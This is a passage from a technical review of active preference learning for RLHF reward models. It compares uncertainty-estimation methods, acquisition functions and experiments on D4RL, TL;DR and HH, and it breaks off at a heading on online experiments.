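- **Laplace approximation:** one trained network with a bell-shaped distribution around its weights, which is wider in directions where the data say little.
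- **Last-layer Monte Carlo:** one trained network with many plausible versions of its final layer, drawn according to how well each explains the answers.
- **PreferenceEKF:** their own method, based on an extended Kalman filter.

A Kalman filter keeps a best estimate and a matrix describing its uncertainty, and corrects both after every observation. The correction is large when the estimate is uncertain and the observation is surprising. A matrix covering every weight in a network would be too big, so Zhou and Biyik trained the network briefly on eight labelled pairs, saved 200 snapshots of its weights along the way, and let the filter adjust the weights only in the 200 main directions in which the snapshots differed. The filter uses each new answer once, whereas the other four methods reuse all the earlier answers after every query.

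The 12 tasks came from D4RL, a public collection of recorded behaviour. They include making robots run and hop, twirling a pen with a robot hand, and navigating mazes. For each task, the program chose from a pool of 150,000 pairs of clips. Every method started with eight labels, then made 60 queries one at a time, so redundancy within a batch couldn't affect the result. A simulated labeller used the Bradley-Terry formula to sample its answers, and about 5% to 15% of them contradicted the true scores.

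Zhou and Biyik ran each method with information-gain queries and with random queries, using the same 12 random seeds. After every answer, they measured the log-likelihood on 3,000 held-out comparisons. They summarised each run by the normalised area under the resulting learning curve, which is larger when a method learns quickly or ends at a high level. They then used one-sided bootstrap tests, which resample the runs many times, to estimate how easily chance could explain an advantage for active querying.

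The first two columns of numbers in the table below come from these tests, and the last two compare each version with the active Kalman filter. Zhou and Biyik report the differences between active versions, and subtracting the gains gives approximate values for the random versions.

| Method | Gain from active querying | p-value | Active version vs active Kalman filter | Random version vs active Kalman filter |
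|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kalman filter | 0.01 | 0.077 | 0 | −0.01 |
| Last-layer Monte Carlo | 0.03 | below 0.001 | −0.01 | −0.04 |
| Deep ensemble | 0.12 | below 0.001 | −0.05 | −0.17 |
| Laplace | 0.04 | 0.011 | −0.21 | −0.25 |
| Dropout | −0.02 | 0.825 | −0.25 | −0.23 |

Active querying beat random choice for the deep ensemble, last-layer Monte Carlo and Laplace. The evidence for Laplace is the weakest of the three, since a simple correction for running five tests would raise its p-value to 0.055. Active querying did not improve dropout, and the active Kalman filter only matched its random version. The paper's tests therefore don't support the claim in its appendix that all five active versions outperformed their random counterparts.

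The Kalman filter with random queries also did better than the deep ensemble with chosen queries. With random queries, switching from the ensemble to the filter improved the area by about 0.16, while choosing queries improved the ensemble's area by 0.12. For a fixed number of labels, the learning method mattered at least as much as the choice of queries.

The results also depended on the acquisition function. When Zhou and Biyik chose queries by disagreement or entropy instead of information gain, neither last-layer Monte Carlo nor the Kalman filter beat random choice. With disagreement, the active Kalman filter did very badly on one pen-twirling dataset and one maze. Last-layer Monte Carlo therefore passes the test with information gain but fails it with disagreement or entropy, even though it estimates uncertainty the same way each time.

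One possible reason is that the paper measures disagreement by counting which clip each sampled network prefers, ignoring how strong the preference is. If half the networks give a clip a 49% chance of being preferred and the other half give it 51%, this measure reaches its maximum, though there is almost nothing to learn from the answer. Christiano and colleagues used only three networks. B-Pref used the variance of the probabilities, which would be close to zero in this case.

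### Learning well without gaining from the choice of questions

The Kalman filter produced the best reward models in this comparison, or at least tied with last-layer Monte Carlo, but selecting queries by uncertainty rather than at random barely improved its results. This may be because there was little room for improvement, since its results with random queries were already within about 0.01 of the best from any method.

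Part of the filter's lead existed before the first query, and the area under the curve includes it. Zhou and Biyik note that the filter often predicted much better than the other methods right after the eight initial labels, and they suggest that the others had overfitted to those labels. In a separate test with active queries and five sampled models per method, the filter's final log-likelihood was −0.22, equivalent to giving the labeller's actual answers a typical probability of 80%. The ensemble's was −0.52, equivalent to 60%. An ensemble that makes more mistakes leaves more room for good queries to improve it.

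This explanation doesn't work for dropout. With random queries it was among the weakest methods, so it had plenty of room to improve, but information gain didn't help. Poor uncertainty estimates are a more likely cause. Zhou and Biyik cite earlier work that found that dropout approximates a network's real uncertainty poorly. Laplace had just as much room to improve and gained only 0.04.

A null result can therefore mean that a method's uncertainty is uninformative, or that the method learns so much from random questions that choosing better ones adds little. The learning curves can make one explanation more plausible, but they can't show conclusively which is right. Zhou and Biyik also checked calibration on one of the running tasks. The Kalman filter had the lowest calibration error of the five methods, so its predicted probabilities were fairly trustworthy there. But calibration concerns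 the whole prediction, including the noise in the labeller's answers, so a well-calibrated model's uncertainty may still not indicate which predictions more data would change.

For the same reason, the size of the gain is a poor way to rank uncertainty estimates. The deep ensemble gained the most by far, partly because it did much worse than the Kalman filter when questions were chosen at random.

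### From simulated answers to people and policies

The differences between reward models mostly disappeared when Zhou and Biyik scored the recorded behaviour with each model and trained a policy on the result. All the active methods led to policies about as good as those trained on the true reward, or slightly worse. When the recordings show expert behaviour, a training algorithm can do well by copying that behaviour and largely ignoring the reward, so some of these tasks may not be sensitive to the quality of the reward model. Christiano and colleagues judged their selection rules by the policy's true score, as did B-Pref. This makes their gains more relevant to practice but harder to attribute to the reward model's uncertainty.

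Zhou and Biyik also tested three tasks with harder inputs, in which the reward model received images instead of the robot's exact position. Active querying helped the Kalman filter somewhat overall, though the benefit varied by task.

Most of these comparisons with random choice used simulated answers. Christiano and colleagues did collect human labels, which on the robotics tasks ranged from half as efficient as simulated labels to equally efficient. On one task human labels worked better, because the instructions asked people to favour a robot that stood upright. But the ablation with random queries used only simulated labels, so it doesn't show whether ensemble variance helped when people gave the answers.

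Zhou and Biyik did run that comparison, using labels that crowdworkers had given for the same kind of tasks. None of the five methods did better with active queries than with random ones, and none predicted the answers well. Zhou and Biyik think this is probably because the workers had different preferences, which a single reward function can't represent. Ordinary noise in the answers could also have contributed. In the main experiment, by contrast, the simulated labeller had one fixed reward function and followed the same Bradley-Terry formula that the reward models assume.

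## Experiments on stored human judgements of text

Tests with real human answers can be fuller for text than for games and robotics, because developers have already published large sets of people's comparisons of texts. Researchers can run active learning on these sets without asking anyone a new question.

### Hiding answers that already exist

These experiments use pool-based selection. The program reveals the stored answer for a pair of texts only when the acquisition function picks that pair, and the researcher tests the reward model on comparisons it hasn't seen.

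The pool in the two main experiments is TL;DR, Stiennon and colleagues' 2020 set of comparisons between machine-written summaries of Reddit posts. It has 92,858 comparisons for training and 50,719 for testing. Researchers use a further 2,284 comparisons, between summaries of CNN and Daily Mail articles (CNN/DM), to check whether a reward model trained on Reddit posts also works on news.

The answers contain the disagreements and mistakes of real people, as well as habits that a simulated labeller following a fixed true score does not have. Gleave and Irving describe an earlier summarisation project that collected 60,000 comparisons but produced a model that copied the opening sentences of each article. Its researchers blamed time pressure, since labellers had preferred copied sentences as a quick guarantee of accuracy.

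The main limitation of stored judgements is that the program can't make new pairs. In *ActiveDPO* (2025), for example, the language model writes new responses after every update, so a reward model has to judge them. A stored pool also usually has one answer per pair, so the program can't ask several people the same question to average out the noise. As the budget approaches the size of the pool, every rule ends up with the same labels, so an experiment can show a label saving only when the budget is much smaller than the pool.

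### The 2022 experiment

Gleave and Irving used a language model with 417 million parameters and limited it to 4,096 labels, about 4% of the TL;DR pool. For each query, the program drew 16 pairs at random and kept the one the acquisition function ranked highest. The network trained on the pairs as they were selected, then trained on them again in shuffled order. Gleave and Irving repeated each experiment with five random seeds.

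The experiments compared random choice with least confidence, ensemble variance and Thompson sampling. None of the three rules gave significantly higher accuracy than random choice. The result was the same with 1,024 labels, and also on CNN/DM. Weak selection is unlikely to be the reason, because the best of 16 random candidates is on average at the 94th percentile of the pool.

There was little reason to expect Thompson sampling to do best, because it favours promising outputs and held-out accuracy gives those no extra weight. For least confidence, Gleave and Irving suspect a different cause: aleatoric uncertainty varies a great deal from pair to pair and is often large enough to mask the epistemic part. Least confidence would then select pairs on which people disagree. Ensemble variance was supposed to avoid this problem, so its failure is the most informative of the three.

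But the experiment could easily have missed a moderate label saving. Gleave and Irving also trained reward models on the whole TL;DR training set and measured how often they agreed with labellers on test pairs:

| Size of reward model | Agreement on TL;DR | Agreement on CNN/DM |
|---|---|---|
| 117 million parameters | 60.7% ± 2.1 | 58.7% ± 3.6 |
| 417 million parameters | 61.8% ± 3.0 | 61.4% ± 5.0 |
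| 1.3 billion parameters | 64.8% ± 1.6 | 65.9% ± 3.3 |

Random guessing would agree with labellers half the time, so even 92,858 labels raised the 417-million-parameter model's accuracy to only 12 points above chance. If the model reached 58% after 4,096 labels and each further doubling of the labels added the same amount, each of the 4.5 doublings from 4,096 to 92,858 would add about 0.85 points. A selection rule that saved a third of the labels would do as well with 4,096 as random choice does with 6,144, a difference of 0.58 of a doubling, or half a point of accuracy. If the model had reached only 55% after 4,096 labels, the same saving would add 0.9 points.

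The margins in the table are 95% confidence intervals from five training runs, and for this model the margin is three points either way. With so few runs, a difference of half a point would be very hard to detect. The result rules out a dramatic improvement, but it doesn't rule out a saving of a third.

### How often labellers agree

Agreement of 62% falls within the 60% to 75% that Melo and colleagues report between labellers. Because labellers disagree this often, even a reward model that predicted exactly how people split on every pair would fail to match many individual answers.

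The best accuracy such a model could reach depends on how the disagreement is distributed across pairs. Suppose two people agree on 60% of pairs. If people split in the same proportion on every pair, the split must be about 72/28, because 0.72² + 0.28² is roughly 0.6. Predicting the majority's choice would then be right 72% of the time. But two people would also agree 60% of the time if everyone agreed on a fifth of the pairs and split evenly on the rest, and the best possible accuracy would then be only 60%. With 75% agreement, the best possible accuracy is between 75% and 85%.

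Least confidence would work very differently on these two datasets. In the first, all pairs are equally noisy, so a prediction nearer 0.5 usually means the model has more to learn. In the second, predictions for four fifths of the pairs should stay near 0.5 however many labels people supply, and least confidence would keep choosing those pairs. Gleave and Irving's explanation of their result assumes that TL;DR is closer to the second.

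Labeller noise doesn't explain all of the 417-million-parameter model's errors, since the 1.3-billion-parameter model learned from the same answers and agreed with labellers three percentage points more often. Agreement also depends on which summaries people compare. Stiennon and colleagues reported agreement between 57% and 68% for their own 1.3-billion-parameter reward model. It was lowest for summaries by a policy already trained on human feedback, which are presumably all fairly good and so harder to tell apart. If so, comparisons become noisier as policies improve, and fewer labels can be saved.

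### Combining uncertainty with variety

Melo and colleagues returned to TL;DR in 2024 with a method called BAL-PM (Bayesian Active Learner for Preference Modeling). To avoid redundant batches, they added a reward for variety to BALD. The method works as follows:

1. A frozen language model converts each prompt and response into a list of numbers, its features.
2. An ensemble of adapters, which are small networks on top of the frozen model, learns to predict preferences from these features. Only the adapters need retraining when new labels arrive.
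3. The program computes the BALD score of every remaining pair from the disagreement between the adapters.
4. It adds a term for how much the pair's prompt would increase the entropy of the prompts chosen so far. Entropy here measures how widely the prompts are spread out in the feature space, so an unfamiliar prompt gets a high value and a near-copy of an earlier prompt gets a low one.
5. It picks the pair with the highest total, updates the entropy term and picks again, until it has a batch of 320.
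6. It reveals the 320 answers, retrains the adapters and starts the next batch.

The entropy term can change within a batch because it depends only on the prompts, but the BALD scores stay fixed because they depend on answers the program hasn't received yet.

An invented example with three pairs shows the effect. Two pairs concern the same post and have BALD scores of 0.20 and 0.19. The third concerns an unrelated post and has a score of 0.12. If two pairs are to be chosen, BALD alone would choose both pairs about the first post. Suppose instead that a pair's score rises by 0.10 when its post is unfamiliar. The first pair is still chosen first, with a total of 0.30. Its post is then familiar, so the second pair has only its 0.19, and the third is chosen next with 0.22.

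BAL-PM needed about 33% fewer labels than random selection on TL;DR (Reddit posts) and 68% fewer on CNN/DM (news). One label chosen by BAL-PM was therefore worth about 1.5 random labels on TL;DR and about 3.1 on CNN/DM. The TL;DR figure is within the range of 1.25 to 2 that noise theory gives for labellers who agree 60% to 75% of the time.

The saving on CNN/DM is above that range, but the theory assumes that the test pairs resemble the pool. All the labels in this experiment were for Reddit posts. A random sample of Reddit comparisons represents other Reddit comparisons but not news, so random choice loses much of its usual advantage. If a few topics dominate the pool, a random sample also concentrates on them, whereas BAL-PM selects prompts unlike those it already has. This may have given it more examples that carry over to news articles.

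Part of the difference from the 2022 result may come from the choice of measure, because Melo and colleagues used log-likelihood, which can improve while accuracy stays the same.

Gleave and Irving suggested that all the pairs might be about equally informative. They proposed finding an upper limit on the benefit of active learning by picking whichever pairs most improved accuracy on held-out data. BAL-PM needed fewer labels on the same dataset, which makes it unlikely that all pairs are equally informative, at least for a reward model with frozen features.

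### How much of the gain is uncertainty

Plain BALD, with the same kind of adapters but no entropy term, saved nothing on TL;DR. Larger base models, with 70 billion and 140 billion parameters, didn't change this, so better features were not enough to make the uncertainty useful by itself.

To separate the effects of BAL-PM's two terms, Melo and colleagues compared the full method with two reduced versions. One was BALD, which lacks the entropy term. The other dropped the uncertainty term, so it spread its queries over unfamiliar prompts regardless of how uncertain the reward model was about people's preferences. The full method did better than both. The 33% saving is relative to random choice, so it includes any benefit from variety alone, and only the full method's margin over the entropy-only version can be attributed to uncertainty.

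Another ablation kept the entropy term but replaced epistemic uncertainty with predictive uncertainty, which is the entropy of the ensemble's average prediction and also includes noise in people's answers. The results got worse. Both versions used the same entropy term to favour varied prompts, so variety is unlikely to explain the difference. This comparison is the study's best evidence that disagreement between the adapters contains information about what the reward model has yet to learn.

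The contents of the batches help explain why BALD couldn't use that information alone. TL;DR includes several pairs of summaries for many posts, and only about 70% of the prompts in BALD's batches were unique, so a batch of 320 had about 224 different posts and 96 repeats. Random batches should contain very few repeats. If the pool had only 10,000 posts with equal numbers of pairs, 320 random draws would produce about five.

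If the model learned nothing from repeated prompts, it would learn from only 224 of BALD's labels per batch, and each would have to be worth 1.43 random labels to match random choice. That is close to the 1.5 that BAL-PM achieved, so repeats on this scale could hide a real benefit. But the model probably did learn something from the repeats, because a second pair about the same post usually includes at least one different summary. On the other hand, a count of unique prompts doesn't account for different posts that are nearly redundant, such as two that describe a quarrel with a flatmate.

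Redundancy can't be the whole explanation, though, because BALD beat random choice on CNN/DM. Both tests used the same labels, so if redundancy had merely wasted some of them, it would have hurt BALD on news as well. BALD's choices seem to have contained useful information, but it was less relevant to typical Reddit posts, where a random sample is hard to improve on.

### Does redundancy explain the 2022 failure?

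Melo and colleagues attribute earlier disappointing results to redundancy among pairs chosen in large batches and to the bias of approximate Bayesian inference in deep networks, especially large language models. Because of this bias, the disagreement in an ensemble may be a poor substitute for the uncertainty that the theory requires.

Redundancy is a more plausible explanation for the results from BALD's batches of 320 than for those from Gleave and Irving's experiment. Their program chose each query from 16 random candidates, which limits near-copies. Over 320 queries, it would draw 5,120 candidates, or 5.5% of the pool. If ten pairs in the pool concerned the same post, two or more would appear among those candidates only about 10% of the time, and each would still have to be chosen over 15 others. The program also selected queries while the network was training, so earlier answers could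 influence later choices.

Sampling 16 candidates does less to prevent labels from being concentrated on a broader type of post. A type that makes up 1% of the pool appears in about 15% of random groups of 16, so a rule that always preferred that type could use about 15% of its labels on it. Some redundancy of this kind is possible, but the 2022 results contain no direct evidence of it.

Biased inference has more support. In a separate test against a labeller whose preferences they knew exactly, Gleave and Irving found that ensemble disagreement was only weakly related to error, and they suspect that the ensemble members were too similar. Noisy answers must also have contributed, but they can't be the only cause, because BAL-PM learned from the same noisy dataset and still saved a third of the labels. Noise keeps any saving small, which makes it easy to miss with five runs and accuracy as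 the measure. Weak uncertainty estimates and an insensitive test together explain the 2022 result more convincingly than redundancy does.

*Reviving The Classics* (Shen, Sun and Ton, 2025), a later benchmark, tested redundancy more directly. It compared eight selection rules on prompts from Anthropic's HH dataset, but publicly available reward models answered the queries instead of people. One rule, BatchBALD, scores a batch as a whole, so a near-copy adds little once the batch contains the original. If redundancy were the main problem with BALD, BatchBALD should largely solve it.

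The best and most stable results came from two versions of D-optimal design, a method from classical statistics. The other methods, including BatchBALD, varied much more between runs. Shen and colleagues also varied the batch size from 125 to 1,000. Smaller batches improved D-optimal design, but the other methods showed no clear trend. Redundancy should get worse as batches grow, so a method limited mainly by redundancy should have improved with smaller batches.

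D-optimal design chooses pairs that together determine all the weights in the reward model's last layer. Suppose the layer has one weight for length and one for tone, and a batch holds two pairs. For each feature, the program sums the squared differences between the responses. In this simple case, it then multiplies the two totals to get the score, called a determinant. Two pairs that each differ by one unit, only in length, score 2 × 0 = 0. A pair that differs only in length and a pair that differs only in tone, each by one unit, score 1 × 1 = 1. The full formula also weights each pair by p(1 − p), which favours pairs whose answers are hard to predict.

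Scoring every possible batch would take too long, so Shen and colleagues used an approximation. They estimated how much the determinant of the entire candidate set would fall without each pair, then chose the pairs whose removal would lower it most. These tend to be pairs that differ in ways few other candidates do.

They suggest that D-optimal design is more robust than BatchBALD because it treats only the last layer as uncertain and fits the earlier layers to the data. A fully Bayesian method must make assumptions about the uncertainty of every weight, and those assumptions may be wrong. This agrees with the explanation based on biased inference. But the labels didn't come from people, so the benchmark can't test how the same rules would perform when people actually disagree.

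### Newer tests with stored human answers

Cercola, Capretti and Formentin (2025), in *Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Bayesian Preference Inference*, built a reward model on a frozen Pythia-70M, a language model with 70 million parameters. They estimated uncertainty only for the roughly 512 weights in the final layer, using the Laplace approximation. Their acquisition function first selects a promising response by Thompson sampling. It then selects an opponent based on both the strength of the response and how uncertain the outcome of the comparison is.

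Such a rule has few choices to make when the answers are already stored. In Cercola and colleagues' version of HH, each record contains one prompt and two responses, so the program cannot choose an opponent and can only decide which record to use. They report better results than a standard RLHF pipeline over three runs, but the standard pipeline's accuracy was only about 55% in one of their tests. Because that baseline is so close to guessing and there were so few runs, the improvement is weak evidence that the uncertainty was informative.

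The HH experiments in *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* are more substantial. The greedy rule had the highest average accuracy, and the learning curves of two other methods help explain why. D-optimal design did well early on but then improved little, while least confidence started slowly and nearly caught up.

In that experiment, D-optimal design did not use the answers, so it could select pairs unlike the earlier ones but could not identify which preferences were still uncertain. Least confidence relied entirely on the model's current predictions, which are poor when the model has seen few labels. The greedy rule uses both kinds of information, as BAL-PM does, but calculates them differently.

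Hidden answers can easily leak into a test of this kind, as they did in the selective sampling baseline. Selective sampling goes through the pairs in random order and takes the first one whose score gap could plausibly be below a small positive threshold. The program had stored each gap as the preferred response's score minus the rejected one's, so a negative estimate meant that the reward model disagreed with the labeller. In real use, nobody would know this before a person answered. The leak should have helped selective sampling, but the greedy rule still did better.

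Both HH experiments and BAL-PM froze the language model, so none of them repeats Gleave and Irving's test, which trained the whole network. Freezing also makes it harder to separate uncertainty from variety. When the score is a weighted sum of fixed features, the model is most uncertain about pairs whose responses differ in ways not seen in earlier pairs, so choosing varied pairs is nearly the same as choosing pairs that reduce epistemic uncertainty. BAL-PM's entropy term can be seen as a rough uncertainty estimate of this kind, based on which prompts people have already judged, not on their answers.

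## Direct comparisons of stated uncertainty with actual error

If uncertainty-driven queries do no better than random ones, the uncertainty estimates may be poor, the acquisition function may be poor, or the pairs in the pool may be about equally informative. The learning curves don't show which. A direct comparison tests the uncertainty estimates without the acquisition function, by checking whether the reward model's error is larger on pairs where its uncertainty is higher.

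Stored human answers can't supply this check, because they don't include the true probabilities.

### A labeller with known probabilities

Gleave and Irving solved this problem by replacing the people with a reward model. They trained one model, the oracle, on all the human comparisons in their training set. For part of the data, they then drew new answers at random from the oracle's predictions. If the oracle gave summary A a probability of 0.8, the answer had an 80% chance of being A. They trained an ensemble on these answers. For every test pair, they could then compare the ensemble's prediction with the exact probability from which the answer was drawn.

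They measured error as the KL divergence between the oracle's and the ensemble's probabilities, a standard measure of the gap between probability distributions. It can be read as the average increase in training loss from using the ensemble's probability instead of the oracle's. It is zero when the two agree, and about 0.08 nats when the oracle gives 0.7 and the ensemble 0.5. They measured uncertainty as the variance of the members' probabilities, as in their query experiment. They calculated the rank correlation between uncertainty and error, which is 1 if both put the pairs in the same order and 0 if the orders are unrelated.

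The correlation between uncertainty and error rose from 0.25 with three ensemble members to at most 0.36 with 42, so uncertainty explained no more than 13% of the variance in error. Larger language models did slightly better. Giving each member its own random sample of the data also seemed to help a little, but the difference wasn't statistically significant.

If uncertainty and error follow a bell-shaped joint distribution after rescaling, these correlations imply how well uncertainty identifies pairs with large errors. The more uncertain of two random pairs would have the larger error 58% of the time with three members and 62% of the time with 42. The query experiment kept the most uncertain of 16 candidates, which would on average be at the 63rd to 68th percentile for error, compared with the 94th if uncertainty ranked the errors perfectly.

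Even an ideal uncertainty estimate gives only the typical size of an error. If the typical error is twice as large on one pair as on another, and errors are normally distributed, the more uncertain pair will have the larger error only 70% of the time, because its prediction will sometimes be nearly right by luck. If the typical error is 1.5 times as large, the figure is 63%, about what the 42-member ensemble achieved. A weak correlation could therefore also mean that the uncertainty is accurate but varies little, in which case all pairs would be about equally informative. The measurement rules out a bad acquisition function as the cause of the weak correlation, but it doesn't completely distinguish inaccurate uncertainty from pairs that are about equally informative.

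Gleave and Irving conclude that poor uncertainty estimates largely explain why their queries failed. BAL-PM later saved labels on the same dataset, which also suggests that the pairs are not all equally informative. Gleave and Irving extrapolate from their results to suggest that thousands of ensemble members might be enough. This seems optimistic, because most of the benefit of averaging over more members should already be present at 42. The random error in a variance estimate is about as large as the variance itself with three members, but only about 22% of it with 42.

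The oracle is also a reward model, so its preferences probably follow patterns that another reward model can learn easily. People's preferences may not follow such patterns, which limits the comparison.

### Good calibration with poor error-tracking

The reward models in the same study were well calibrated. Gleave and Irving sorted predictions into ten groups by confidence and checked how often the predictions in each group matched the human answers. Calibration was better for larger models and for models trained on more data.

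In *Preparing for Debate AI with Geoffrey Irving* (2022), the podcast host Filan asked how both findings could be true. Irving replied that calibration concerns total uncertainty, while the correlation concerns only the epistemic part. The ensemble was calibrated overall, but he said "we've failed to do the separation".

Suppose an ensemble assigns a probability of 0.7 to the summary it ranks higher in each of 100 pairs. People prefer that summary 90% of the time in half of the pairs and 50% of the time in the other half. The higher-ranked summary then wins about 45 + 25 = 70 times, so the ensemble is calibrated, although every prediction is off by 0.2. If all the members predict 0.7, their disagreement is zero, and no acquisition function based on disagreement will select these pairs.

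### Members that are too alike

Gleave and Irving suspect that ensemble members fine-tuned from one language model are too similar, and they link this to a trade-off. Fine-tuning needs few labels because the reward model stays close to the pretrained one, but that closeness also prevents the members from modeling the data in different ways.

They propose several remedies:

- pretraining several smaller language models separately
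- building uncertainty into pretraining, for example with dropout
- using a hypermodel, a network that turns random noise into the weights of a reward model and so simulates a very large ensemble
- fine-tuning only the bias terms, which are a small share of the parameters, so that many more members fit in memory

Hypermodels and bias-only tuning reduce the resources a large ensemble needs, but its members may still be too alike if they all start from the same language model. In the interview with Filan, Irving was less sure of this explanation, saying that the shared starting model probably played a part but that there could be other causes. Melo and colleagues, for instance, attribute the failed queries partly to redundant batches, though redundancy can't explain a weak correlation measured without any queries.

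In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) tested the effect of shared pretraining. At each of three sizes, from 220 million to 3 billion parameters, they pretrained five T5 language models that differed only in random seed. They fine-tuned each one five times, giving 25 reward models per task and size. On familiar data, the 25 models were about equally accurate. On TL;DR, for example, the mid-sized models averaged 69.3% accuracy, with a standard deviation of 0.7 points.

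The differences appeared when one reward model was used to select the highest-scoring response from many candidates. Reward models from the same pretraining run also tended to overrate that response, while those from other runs scored it significantly lower. The gap persisted in larger models. With 16 candidates, two reward models from different runs ranked different responses first more than half the time.

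This is good evidence that shared pretraining produces shared errors. Ensembles built from separate pretraining runs also led to better policies than ensembles that shared one. But Eisenstein and colleagues found that some errors persisted. Policies trained for helpfulness overused formulaic answer formats, and those trained to write good summaries became too verbose, because every member of the ensemble rewarded these habits. Separate pretraining can't correct a misleading pattern in the preference data that all the members learn from. It also takes a lot of compute, and researchers since 2022 have mostly looked for ways to get a spread of predictions from one language model with less.

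### Four methods on one benchmark

*RewardUQ* compares four such methods. The first is an ensemble of 20 small networks (heads) on top of a frozen language model. The second is an ensemble of eight LoRA adapters, which are small sets of trainable changes to the language model's own layers. The third uses direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a language model on comparisons without a separate reward model. It scores a response by how much training has raised its probability, and does this 20 times with random parts of the network switched off. The fourth is a Bayesian linear head, which is a weighted sum of frozen features with the same kind of uncertainty formula as APO.

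The starting models were Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters, though the LoRA and dropout methods were used only on models with up to 4 billion. Some runs started from Skywork models, versions of Qwen3 that their developers had already tuned for reward modelling on about 26 million comparisons. All the tests used RewardBench, a public set of comparisons covering chat, safety and reasoning.

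Each method puts an interval around every score. A prediction counts as confident if the intervals of the two responses don't overlap. The confident-true rate is the share of all pairs on which the model is confident and right, and the confident-false rate is the share on which it is confident and wrong.

An invented example shows what these rates measure that accuracy and calibration do not. Three models judge the same 100 pairs, each of which has a clear right answer. For every pair, each model gives a probability of 0.7 to the response it scores higher, and each model is right 70 times. All three therefore have the same accuracy and perfect calibration, and they differ only in the widths of their intervals.

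| Model | Confident, right | Confident, wrong | Unsure, right | Unsure, wrong | Ranking score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 45 | 5 | 25 | 25 | 0.48 |
| B | 35 | 15 | 35 | 15 | 0.12 |
| C | 70 | 30 | 0 | 0 | 0.24 |

Labeling the 50 pairs on which model A is uncertain would reveal 25 of its 30 errors. Labeling 50 pairs on which model B is uncertain would reveal 15 errors, no more than labeling 50 random pairs would on average. Model C has no uncertainty.

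The last column is the score that *RewardUQ* uses to rank models. With a for accuracy, CT for the confident-true rate and CF for the confident-false rate, it is:

CT / (a + 0.2(1 − a)) − CF / ((1 − a) + 0.2a)

The factor of 0.2 is a compromise between rewarding accuracy and rewarding confidence where it is warranted. As a result, model C beats model B even though neither has informative uncertainty. A model with no uncertainty and 90% accuracy would score 0.62 and beat model A. A high ranking score therefore does not prove that a model's uncertainty estimates are good.

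The Bayesian linear head scored highest in most settings but trailed the ensemble of heads on one of the three training datasets. The starting model's size and whether it had already been trained on reward modelling affected scores more than the uncertainty method did. Starting from Skywork models helped most with methods that keep the language model frozen, because those methods can't improve its features. The Skywork models also raised plain accuracy, which accounts for part of their higher ranking scores.

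Increasing model size brought diminishing returns. *RewardUQ* attributes this to overconfidence, which the ranking score penalises. As models grew, they became confident on more of the pairs they got right, but confident errors declined more slowly. The methods were hard to tell apart by calibration, because the average gap between predicted and observed frequencies was usually below 0.10 for all of them.

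The confidence rates also depend on the chosen interval width. The intervals extend two standard deviations either side of the score for the ensemble of heads and for dropout, but only half a standard deviation for the Bayesian head. Wider intervals would make some confident predictions unsure, but they wouldn't change how pairs rank by uncertainty, and only that ranking matters for choosing queries. *RewardUQ* didn't run any query experiments, so it's still unknown whether its best-ranked methods would reduce the number of labels needed.

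### Errors on unfamiliar data

Uncertainty estimates may be more useful when the test data differ from the training data, because some pairs then resemble the training data much less than others do. Gleave and Irving found the highest correlation between uncertainty and error on news summaries, and their reward models were trained only on Reddit posts.

Xu, Lu and colleagues (2025) provide stronger evidence in *Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain*. They trained a single eight-billion-parameter reward model on 6,766 human comparisons using SNGP, a method in which uncertainty grows with a pair's distance from the training data, measured in the model's internal features. Uncertainty was higher on both RewardBench and RM-Bench than on data like the training set. RM-Bench is the harder of the two and is designed to expose biases towards particular writing styles. On both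 benchmarks, accuracy fell as uncertainty rose.

Chance can't explain that relationship, since the p-values were below 10⁻²⁹ and 10⁻¹³⁶. But the samples were large (2,985 and 11,943 pairs), so p-values near those limits correspond to rank correlations of only about 0.2. That figure isn't directly comparable with Gleave and Irving's 0.36, because Xu and colleagues could score each prediction only as right or wrong.

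They also tested whether the uncertainty was useful in practice. They selected some of the pairs, either by uncertainty or at random, and replaced the reward model's verdicts on them with those of DeepSeek-R1, a more accurate but much slower language model.

| Benchmark | Share sent | Accuracy with none sent | Random pairs sent | Uncertain pairs sent | All pairs sent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench | 42.5% | 87.3% | 89.1% | 91.6% | 92.3% |
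| RM-Bench | 44.1% | 68.0% | 77.1% | 81.9% | 88.1% |

On RM-Bench, sending the most uncertain 44% of pairs to DeepSeek-R1 achieved 69% of the improvement available from sending them all, while random selection achieved 45%. On RewardBench, the figures were 86% and 36%. Selecting by uncertainty therefore found pairs that the reward model got wrong and DeepSeek-R1 got right. But Xu and colleagues compared it only with random selection. Sending the pairs with predictions closest to 0.5 might have worked just as well, without any estimate of epistemic uncertainty.

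Some methods have a mathematical guarantee, but it usually fails on unfamiliar data. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) uses conformal prediction, which uses held-out examples with known scores to adjust a model's intervals. For 90% coverage with 999 such examples, the program calculates how far each interval must widen to include the known score, sorts these amounts and widens the intervals for new responses by the 900th smallest. The guarantee assumes that new responses are exchangeable with the held-out ones, meaning they could have come from the same sample. Pan and colleagues point out that a policy in training inevitably produces responses unlike the reward model's training data.

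Errors on unfamiliar data can also be biased in one direction. Process reward models estimate the chance that a partly finished solution will end in a correct answer, and these estimates are easy to test because a program can check the final answers. *Know What You Don't Know* (2025) found that such models consistently overestimated the chance of success. The overestimates were larger on harder competition problems and when a weaker language model was writing the solution.

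*Process Reward Modeling with Reliability- and Conservatism-Aware Bayesian Belief* (2026) also found larger overestimates on unfamiliar problems, and it divides the error into two parts. Suppose a process reward model predicts an 80% chance of success from a partial solution. The solver that produced its training data would succeed 70% of the time from there, and the current solver 50% of the time. Of the 30-point error, 10 points are a mistake about the original solver, which more data of the same kind could reduce. The other 20 points come from the change of solver. The members of an ensemble trained on the original solver's results could all predict 70% and still be wrong by those 20 points.

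## Online experiments in which a model stands in for the human

The 2022 experiment on stored summaries could only use existing pairs, whereas online querying creates new ones. It also keeps bringing in unfamiliar responses, where uncertainty seems to track error most closely. An online experiment repeats four steps:

1. A language model writes several candidate responses to a prompt.
2. An acquisition function chooses two of them.
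3. A simulated labeller picks the better one.
4. The program updates the reward model, and in some experiments the language model too.

In an online experiment, the acquisition function can select two strong answers that differ in exactly the respect the reward model is uncertain about, even if no stored dataset contains such a pair. But each rule needs new labels for every run. Comparing four rules over five runs of 40,000 queries each, the scale on which Dwaracherla and colleagues worked, takes 800,000 labels. At five minutes per comparison, one person would need over 30 years of full-time work to provide them, so a model provides the labels instead.

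### Epistemic neural networks

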